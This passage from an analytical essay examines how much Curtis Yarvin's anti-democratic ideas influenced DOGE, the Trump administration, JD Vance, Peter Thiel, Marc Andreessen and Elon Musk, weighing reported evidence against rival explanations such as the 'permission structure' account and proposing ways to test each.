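| Terms | Pensions | Pay until 30 September 2025 for staff who agreed to resign; dismissal for many others |
| Replacement | New bodies, designed before the inauguration | Mostly none |

The job figures come from the Office of Personnel Management and include ordinary retirements, so they overstate DOGE's effect. First Draft (2025) quotes the offer of paid resignation, which promised staff a "dignified, fair departure". This offer is the closest match to Yarvin's pensions, although the pay lasted eight months rather than for life.

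Musk and Yarvin differ most in their aims. Civilian pay and benefits cost the government roughly $300 billion a year, so Musk could not have saved $2 trillion even by dismissing every civilian employee. Dismissals make more sense as an attack on a hostile bureaucracy, which is how Yarvin meant them. But such an attack requires a replacement for the bureaucracy. The State Department took over what remained of USAID, the foreign aid agency. Elsewhere managers often had to undo the cuts, as when the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons dismissed hundreds of workers in February 2025 and called most of them back within days.

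The administration also stopped short of Yarvin's advice on the courts. Several judges accused officials of disobeying orders, but in 2025 Trump's lawyers appealed against unfavourable rulings rather than declaring them advisory. They often won, as in July, when the Supreme Court let the government go ahead with plans for mass layoffs while the case against them continued.

The best evidence that DOGE drew on Yarvin comes from Jamison and Dwoskin's *Curtis Yarvin helped inspire DOGE. Now he scorns it* (Washington Post, May 2025). Two people who had advised DOGE told the reporters the resemblance was no accident. One said it was an "open secret" that everyone in a policymaking role had read Yarvin, and one credited him with "the most crisp articulation" of what DOGE was trying to do. An adviser also used the word "cathedral". Yarvin says he has never met Musk.

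The accounts of two advisers, at least one of them anonymous, show that people around DOGE knew and liked Yarvin's ideas, but not that DOGE would have acted differently without him. Its approach has other likely sources. Trump had tried to make tens of thousands of civil servants easier to dismiss in October 2020. Musk had cut most of Twitter's staff after he bought the company in 2022, and the government's resignation offer went out under the subject line "Fork in the Road", which he had used at Twitter. Joshua Tait told the Post that DOGE would probably have existed anyway, but that Yarvin "does own" it because he spent years supplying a justification. The Bulwark also rejects the idea that DOGE carried out a master plan of Yarvin's. The evidence supports the smaller role of supplying a justification better than it supports one adviser's description of Yarvin as "the brain".

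### Too aggressive and not aggressive enough

Yarvin wrote an approving post after the new administration's first week, but on 7 March 2025, in "Barbarians and Mandarins", he gave Trump a C-minus. According to emptywheel, who quotes the post at length, he sorted the president's people into barbarians, who had no experience of Washington and wanted to destroy things, and mandarins, who had experience and wanted to run things. He thought neither group had worked out what it was trying to achieve, and he called the mandarins "the most convincing grifters of all" because they acted without a strategy. He did praise the way Trump's staff created DOGE, calling it the "gold standard" for turning old institutions to new uses. They had taken over the United States Digital Service, a small office that improved government websites, and given it a purpose its founders never imagined.

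He was harsher when he spoke to the Post two months later, comparing DOGE to chimpanzees trying to play Wagner. His main example was science, where the administration had frozen grants and dismissed staff at the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, and leading researchers were leaving. Yarvin would have offered them more money and less paperwork to win their loyalty. In April he had also criticised the arrests of foreign students over their views on Israel, but only because the arrests gave the other side a villain. He had no moral objection to them.

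These complaints follow from a strategy he described to Prokop in 2022. He said that regime change would take a generation and could come only when liberal elites lost faith in the system, since nobody outside could force them out. He regretted the Supreme Court's abortion ruling that year because it had roused Democrats. On this view, cuts that enrage scientists but leave their institutions standing are the worst possible policy.

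The political philosopher Danielle Allen, who debated Yarvin at Harvard that spring, thought his ideas had given DOGE a blueprint and were themselves the source of the harm. She did not accept that DOGE had distorted them. She is right that an unchecked executive can easily do this sort of damage, and RAGE would have dismissed far more people. But DOGE did not reward scientists, and Yarvin had recommended pensions long before 2025. He never explained why an unrestrained ruler would choose the patient approach over the vengeful one.

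Yarvin meanwhile said that the administration had done too little. *Curtis Yarvin's Plot Against America* (Kofman, 2025), a New Yorker profile, reported that he dismissed Trump's first months as a "vibes coup" and expected a backlash unless a full takeover followed. In July he wrote in *Gray Mirror* that the administration had "started to slow down".

### One election left

In August 2026 Yarvin published "A real path to grand politics", an essay that divides politics into two kinds. He defines petty politics by "habitual obedience, sincere cooperation, and regular procedure" (quoted in Beauchamp 2026, *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin*). In grand politics every rule is open and "anything can happen". Yarvin thinks petty politics always stalls, so reform within the rules cannot save the country. Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, drew a similar distinction,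 holding that the sovereign is whoever decides when the normal rules no longer apply.

Democrats won both houses of Congress that November. Yarvin responded on 4 November with *The midterm postmortem* (2026), which describes American parties as armies and elections as wars between them. He wrote that Democrats have an army, with "absolute" discipline in Congress and voters who turn out without needing an agenda, while Republicans have only a label, because each of their politicians raises his own money and makes his own deals. If Democrats win in 2028, he thinks they will probably create a permanent one-party state and govern the whole country like California. In his view, that leaves "only one remaining election", and whichever party wins it must destroy the other as an effective force.

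He wants Trump to resign at once so that Vance can run as the incumbent, and he wants Republicans to spend two years building a real party. He thinks winning the White House would not be enough, because Congress is the true chief executive of the federal agencies. A president would need either a "completely tame Congress" that passes whatever he sends it, or a new reading of the Constitution that frees the executive from both the legislature and the courts. Yarvin says the second option would make the executive a "coequal branch", but the executive commands the police and the army, so it would outrank the other two branches if neither could bind it.

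Seventeen years earlier he had told his readers to stay out of parties. His new advice is more practical, and its diagnosis has some merit, since Congress does create the agencies and fund them. The forecast of a one-party state is much weaker. Beauchamp objects that every election is a contest for power and that Yarvin presents no evidence that radicals have captured the Democratic Party. House Democrats had just chosen Hakeem Jeffries, a moderate, as their candidate for Speaker by 251 votes to 11. This would not persuade Yarvin, because he thinks moderates and radicals want the same things and disagree only about how fast to move.

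Recent history is harder for him to dismiss. Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2021 and 2022, but lost the House in the 2022 election and the presidency and Senate in 2024. They also don't always vote together. In November 2025, eight senators from their caucus voted with Republicans to end a government shutdown, against the wishes of most of their colleagues. Yarvin also writes in the same post that, judging by the effects of elections, the country has been a one-party state since 1933. If so, it is unclear why losing in 2028 would matter so much.

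### Could his explanation be wrong?

Yarvin says that policies had nothing to do with the midterm defeat, and he mocks commentators who blame either Trump's agenda or the failure to carry it out. Gonzales (2026), in *Death of MAGA*, argues that voters rejected the agenda. The usual midterm swing against the president's party could also explain part of the result, since that party lost House seats in 20 of the 22 midterm elections from 1938 to 2022. These accounts can be tested against each other. If organisation decided the election, Democrats should have gained mainly by getting more of their own supporters to vote. If Gonzales is right, many people who voted for Trump in 2024 should have switched sides, especially those who disliked what he had done since.

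Yarvin's broader claim that the administration failed because it took too little power is much harder to test. He predicted a backlash, and one came. Even Carter (2026), an opponent, credits him in *Curtis Yarvin Was Right About Everything* with seeing early that Trump's people had neither the knowledge nor the will to finish off American democracy. But anyone who thought Trump was taking too much power would also have predicted a backlash.

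Other countries offer some evidence. Nayib Bukele of El Salvador followed something close to Yarvin's plan. His party won a large majority in the legislature in 2021 and immediately replaced the judges of the constitutional court, and in 2022 it approved emergency powers that it has renewed ever since. The murder rate fell from about 18 per 100,000 people in 2021 to about 2 in 2024, and voters re-elected him by a huge margin even though the constitution had barred a second consecutive term. The police also jailed more than 80,000 people, many without a trial. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, but the legislature voted it down within hours and the constitutional court removed him from office four months later.

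Yarvin can count Bukele as a success and say that Yoon failed because he had no mandate and no compliant legislature. That is a reasonable reading of the two cases, but Yarvin can explain away any leader's failure by pointing to some power the leader did not take. To make his theory testable, he would have to say in advance how much power is enough and what results should follow by when. He wants the leader to have absolute power, which no American president could have without first disabling the institutions that might remove him. Americans could therefore discover that Yarvin was wrong only after they had lost the ordinary means of correcting the mistake.

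His 2025 complaints are easier to check. He said that officials had no plan and had needlessly driven away skilled people. If that is why they failed, agencies whose new managers planned carefully and kept their experts should have done better than other agencies under the same president and laws. A president could correct both faults without new powers.

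## How much influence he has had on technology and political leaders

Yarvin has given different people very different accounts of his influence. He made his boldest claim privately, shortly after the November 2016 election, in an email to Milo Yiannopoulos, then an editor at the right-wing news site Breitbart. BuzzFeed News' *Here's How Breitbart and Milo Smuggled White Nationalism* (2017), which draws on leaked correspondence, reports that Yarvin said he had been "coaching Thiel", referring to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and one of the few technology investors who had backed Trump that year. When Yiannopoulos agreed that Thiel needed guidance, Yarvin replied, "Less than you might think!" He said he had watched the election at Thiel's house and that Thiel was "fully enlightened, just plays it very carefully".

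The second message weakens the first, since Thiel would need little coaching if he were already fully enlightened. In *The Moldbug Variations* (2017), Corey Pein thought Yarvin was partly boasting and doubted that Thiel went to him for tactical advice, but he was sure the two men discussed politics as friends.

In February 2017 Politico reported that Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist and the former head of Breitbart, read Yarvin's blog and was in touch with him through an intermediary. Yarvin told Vox that he had no contact with Bannon at all. He joked to The Atlantic that his man in the White House was Bronze Age Pervert, a pseudonymous far-right author. Nothing came of the rumours, according to *Mencius Moldbug*, an essay in the journal boundary 2.

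The leaked emails do show an indirect link between Yarvin and Bannon. In March 2016 Yiannopoulos asked Yarvin for ideas for a Breitbart guide to the alt-right, the online far right of those years, and later sent him drafts. Bannon saw the article before it ran, so he had probably seen Yarvin's name by then. But he said he was glad to find a different thinker in it, Julius Evola, an Italian philosopher whom fascists admired.

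The same correspondence gives outsiders a rare chance to compare Yarvin's private advice with what the recipient did. In November 2015 Yarvin told Yiannopoulos to treat his neo-Nazi followers with "patronizing contempt". Yiannopoulos thanked him but did not follow the advice. The following April he sang in a Dallas bar while admirers gave Nazi salutes, which he says he was too short-sighted to see. That month he also tried to book a neo-Nazi hacker for his podcast.

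By 2025 Yarvin was playing down his importance. In a New York Times interview published on 18 January, two days before Trump's second inauguration, he said reports of a friendship with Vance were "definitely overstated", called himself an outsider and did not expect to attend the inauguration. He said his ideas spread mostly through "the staffers who swim in this very online soup". But he also volunteered that he had sent an article to people working on the presidential transition, and when the interviewer pressed him for a name, he gave Marc Andreessen's.

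Jamison and Dwoskin reported that Yarvin spent the inauguration weekend in Washington, where he went to several exclusive parties, including one at Thiel's mansion. Politico described him as an informal guest of honour at a gala hosted by his publisher. The Nerd Reich's *J.D. Vance calls Curtis Yarvin a 'reactionary fascist'* quotes an interview with him that Politico published on 30 January. Yarvin said he had met Vance once since the election, at a party, where Vance greeted him with "Yarvin, you reactionary fascist". Yarvin replied that he was glad he had not stopped Vance from getting elected. He did not think Vance had meant the greeting badly, or particularly well.

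So Yarvin claimed close ties when talking privately to someone he might impress, but denied them in public, where they might embarrass the people concerned. Danielle Allen, his opponent in the Harvard debate, told the Post that she was not sure he was "a reliable witness to his own views". His remark about staffers is more credible than the rest. Max Read, who writes a newsletter on technology and politics, suspects that Yarvin was trying to do Vance and Trump a favour, but thinks he was fairly honest about the staffers. Four months later, the two DOGE advisers gave the Post a similar account from their side.

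### Peter Thiel

Thiel's connection with Yarvin is the oldest and best documented. Yarvin says that Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested $250,000 in Tlon, the company behind Urbit. The firm declined to comment on the figure, but Julia Black of The Information also reported the investment in 2024. The sum was small for Thiel, who gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. The investment is also weak evidence of Thiel's politics, because Tlon is a computing company. Jaan Tallinn, the founding engineer of Skype, who is not considered a neoreactionary, was another early investor.

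Yarvin's friendship with Thiel is better evidence of his influence than Thiel's money. In February 2020 Yarvin made his first public appearance in five years, at a live podcast in Los Angeles. The organiser told Tablet that Yarvin was "truly radioactive" at the time, but Thiel still came, drank cheap beer and ate pizza. In 2014 Yarvin had congratulated Pein on a book deal that Pein had mentioned only to a few people at his magazine. One of them had told Thiel, and Pein concluded that Thiel had told Yarvin.

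Thiel's views overlap with Yarvin's but may not come from him. His much-quoted statement that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible" dates from 2009, two years after Yarvin started his blog. But Thiel had attacked the politics of American universities as early as 1995, in *The Diversity Myth*, a book he wrote with David Sacks. In April 2008 he put $500,000 into a plan for self-governing communities at sea, seven months before Yarvin proposed Patchwork. Yarvin had already sketched his corporate state by then, so Thiel could have read him first. However, Thiel was a libertarian and a longtime critic of universities, and he could have reached similar views on his own.

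In 2014 a Times reporter asked Thiel about an article in which Pein had linked him to Yarvin. Thiel called it a "full-on conspiracy theory" and said he found it "vaguely flattering". He denied that anyone was plotting the future but not that he knew or agreed with Yarvin, so Pein is wrong to complain that he denied nothing. Thiel was more specific in 2023, when he told The Atlantic that Yarvin was an "interesting and powerful" historian but that he did not think the ideas would work. He expected an American version of one-man rule to resemble Xi Jinping's China or Vladimir Putin's Russia, which is close to what Yarvin's critics say. Tablet had noted a year earlier that Thiel no longer rejected democracy, "in public at least". Anyone who believes that he is guarded in public will discount the 2023 comment too, but nothing Thiel says could count as evidence against that suspicion.

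### Marc Andreessen

Andreessen, who co-wrote one of the first popular web browsers, runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which was also an early investor in Tlon. He has called Yarvin a friend and cited his ideas. Two people familiar with DOGE's formation told Jamison and Dwoskin that Andreessen helped recruit its staff. He was therefore in a position to choose other readers of Yarvin, though no one has reported that he selected people for that reason.

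The article that Yarvin sent Andreessen during the transition was an extract from the diary of Harold Ickes, Roosevelt's interior secretary. It describes a 1933 cabinet meeting where the president personally went through a list of public works and threw out projects he disliked. Read finds it comical that a supposed intellectual godfather was forwarding articles about Roosevelt. But people do pass on ideas this way, and the extract illustrated Yarvin's argument that a president should run the government like a chief executive. Nobody has reported whether Andreessen read it.

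Marc Andreessen's political history makes it hard to give Yarvin much credit for his turn to Trump. Andreessen endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016, when his firm had already invested in Yarvin's company, Tlon, and came out for Trump only in 2024. In January 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had switched because of politically radical young employees and the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence. Business interests and irritation with his own staff are enough to account for the change. Later that year he posted that one can read "Yarvin without becoming a monarchist". Taken at face value, this means that he finds Yarvin's account of the present useful without adopting his monarchism.

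### JD Vance

No politician as senior as Vance has cited Yarvin so directly. In 2021, while running for the Senate, Vance told a podcast, "There's this guy, Curtis Yarvin, who's written about some of these things." He then advised Trump, if he returned to office, to fire every mid-level bureaucrat, "replace them with our people" and defy the courts when they objected, as Andrew Jackson supposedly had. Blake Masters, another former employee of Thiel's, also referred to RAGE when he ran for the Senate in Arizona.

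Yarvin wanted to close the agencies, but Vance wanted to keep the jobs and give them to loyal people. American presidents did this openly for most of the nineteenth century, and Jackson was the best-known defender of the practice. Vance was much closer to Yarvin on the courts, as Yarvin also thinks a president may treat rulings as advice. As vice president, Vance has been more guarded. In February 2025 he wrote that judges may not control the executive's "legitimate power", which leaves open who decides what is legitimate.

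It is unclear how well Yarvin and Vance know each other. Yarvin says they met at social gatherings when Vance worked for Thiel, before he entered politics, and again at the party in January 2025. An adviser to Vance told CNN that they had met "like once". The accounts conflict unless the adviser was speaking very loosely. Vance has an obvious reason to keep his distance from a man who wants to abolish elections. But a politician can adopt ideas from someone he has never met, so the number of meetings is a limited measure of Yarvin's influence on him.

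On the radio programme *On Point* in July 2024, Ian Ward of Politico argued that thinkers such as Yarvin mostly justify new regimes in the abstract and rarely offer concrete policies. He said Vance names them partly to show a certain crowd that he is one of them. The journalist Gil Duran, who writes The Nerd Reich, replied that there was a concrete plan in Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's programme for a second Trump term, which he said would remove up to 500,000 officials.

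Ward underrates how practical Yarvin can be, because dismissing the civil service is a very concrete policy. But Duran's example points to a large Washington think tank rather than to Yarvin. Duran also noticed that Vance had compared his plans to the purge of Saddam Hussein's party in Iraq, as had Balaji Srinivasan, another technology investor. When several people in one circle use the same phrase, it is very hard to tell who got it from whom.

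### Elon Musk

Musk seems to have had no contact with Yarvin while running DOGE. In the spring of 2025 Yarvin said they had never met, and told a group of critics at Harvard, "I don't see him thinking like me." He answered "I wish" when one of them insisted that Musk was fulfilling the neoreactionary dream.

Musk left the government at the end of May and fell out with Trump. In July he announced a new party, the America Party, and the New York Times reported that he had spoken to Yarvin about it. Mediaite's *Elon Musk Reportedly Asked Far-Right Blogger Who Wants America to Be Run* quotes the Times's interpretation that the call showed "how broadly the billionaire is casting about for advice". By August the Wall Street Journal was reporting that Musk had cooled on the party. The call shows that Musk knew who Yarvin was and thought him worth consulting, but it came too late to explain anything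 that DOGE did.

Musk came closer to Yarvin's conclusions in an interview that the right-wing broadcaster Tim Pool released in December 2026. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Says ‘Maybe Monarchy’s Actually Underrated’*, reports that Pool raised the subject by saying young people no longer believed in democracy. Musk said his bias was still towards democracy, but "maybe monarchy's actually underrated", depending on the monarch. Yarvin shared the remark with the comment "It's happening".

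Yarvin's delight is not evidence that he had anything to do with it, and Novak does not report that Musk mentioned him. A more interesting resemblance is Musk's claim in the same interview that rich self-described democracies are really bureaucracies. Yarvin has argued this for almost twenty years, but so have many other people who dislike regulators. Musk then wrote on X that he wished America were an oligarchy, because that would be better than rule by bureaucrats. Someone who had learned Yarvin's theory from him would probably not have put it that way, because in that theory the bureaucracy is the oligarchy.

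### Programme, permission or publicity

Those who believe that Yarvin supplied a programme can trace it through named people. He proposed dismissing the civil service years before anyone in power tried it. Two of Thiel's former employees cited the proposal when they ran for office, and one of them is now vice president. Another friend of Yarvin's helped to staff DOGE, whose advisers told the Post that its policymakers had all read him. A programme can still count as one when its followers depart from it, as the Bolsheviks did from Marx. But this view explains the Trump administration's broad direction much better than the details. The administration ignored most of what was peculiar to Yarvin's plan, such as lifelong pensions and new institutions designed in advance.

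Nobody has yet documented Yarvin's influence on a policy as clearly as James Sherk's influence on Trump's October 2020 civil-service order. In 2019 Sherk, a White House aide who had worked at the Heritage Foundation, found a clause in civil-service law that seemed to let a president make policy staff easier to dismiss, and Trump based the order on it.

The Bulwark doubts that Yarvin has had "real, specific influence" and argues that he instead built a "permission structure", a set of justifications that lets people change how they think and act. Suppose a founder is annoyed that his staff want pronouns in email signatures. On his own, he may feel petty. If he accepts Yarvin's theory of the Cathedral, he can see the signatures as part of the same system that misgoverns the country, and his annoyance as political insight. He can also use the theory to dismiss climate scientists as people who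 promote a crisis because it gives them power, and to see founders like himself as natural princes. The Bulwark adds that Yarvin's hostility to regulation suits companies that are building artificial intelligence and want few restrictions.

The idea that Yarvin gives his readers permission, rather than a programme, explains why his admirers keep his diagnosis and drop the rest, as Thiel and Andreessen both say they do. Giving permission is not a minor kind of influence. Plenty of people want things they would be ashamed to demand, and a writer who removes the shame can change what they do. But the claim is hard to refute, because one can say of almost any convert that he must already have been inclined that way.

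Yarvin may also be influenced by the powerful people he influences. In The New Yorker's podcast *The Man Who Thinks Trump Should Be King* (2025), Ava Kofman says that Yarvin has great influence on the right, but that he gets many of his ideas from conversations with powerful people in Silicon Valley and Washington. That would fit a change in his theory. He once wanted shareholders who could dismiss the ruler, but he dropped them while he was becoming better known to men who might imagine themselves as ruler. The timing is only suggestive, since he could have changed his mind for other reasons.

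Read thinks the press has exaggerated Yarvin's influence. Presidential power, bureaucratic waste and liberal control of culture have preoccupied American conservatives for forty years, so a reporter can connect almost anything Trump does with something Yarvin wrote. Those acts usually have a simpler explanation, such as greed or Trump's temperament. Read compares Yarvin to a baseball prospect with dozens of magazine profiles and "no clear wins", and suspects that fellow 2000s bloggers Steve Sailer and Mickey Kaus are at least as important to Trump's politics. Journalists have an incentive to prefer Yarvin, because a monarchist makes a better story than civil-service law. Doubts about democracy have also spread far beyond his readership. In a June 2026 poll that Novak cites, only about half of Americans under 30 called democracy vital to the American system, compared with 81% of those aged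 60 and over.

Read was writing in the first days of the second Trump administration, however, before the DOGE advisers spoke to the Post. He guessed that Yarvin mattered mainly to junior staff. The advisers' accounts support that guess, but they also make Yarvin's influence look larger than Read suggested, because in 2025 fairly junior people were deciding which parts of the government to cut.

Private records from DOGE could help to settle the matter. If Yarvin supplied a programme, his proposals should appear in planning documents written before officials had settled on a course. If he supplied permission, people should mainly have quoted him afterwards, to reassure themselves or persuade hesitant colleagues. If the press has exaggerated his influence, the documents should show that the plans came from Sherk, Project 2025 and Musk's methods at Twitter, with Yarvin appearing mostly in jokes.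 It would also help to know when each person first read him and what they believed before. Andreessen's endorsement of Clinton, for example, shows that he could know and fund Yarvin for years without moving to the right.

Yarvin's influence can be tested without access to private files by watching whether Trump and Vance follow his latest advice. The shrinking of the civil service is weak evidence of his influence because many people wanted it. Far fewer have joined him in calling on Trump to resign so that Vance can run in 2028 as the sitting president. If Trump did so, and Vance then began turning the Republicans into the disciplined party that Yarvin described in November 2026, it would be much harder to believe that this was a coincidence.
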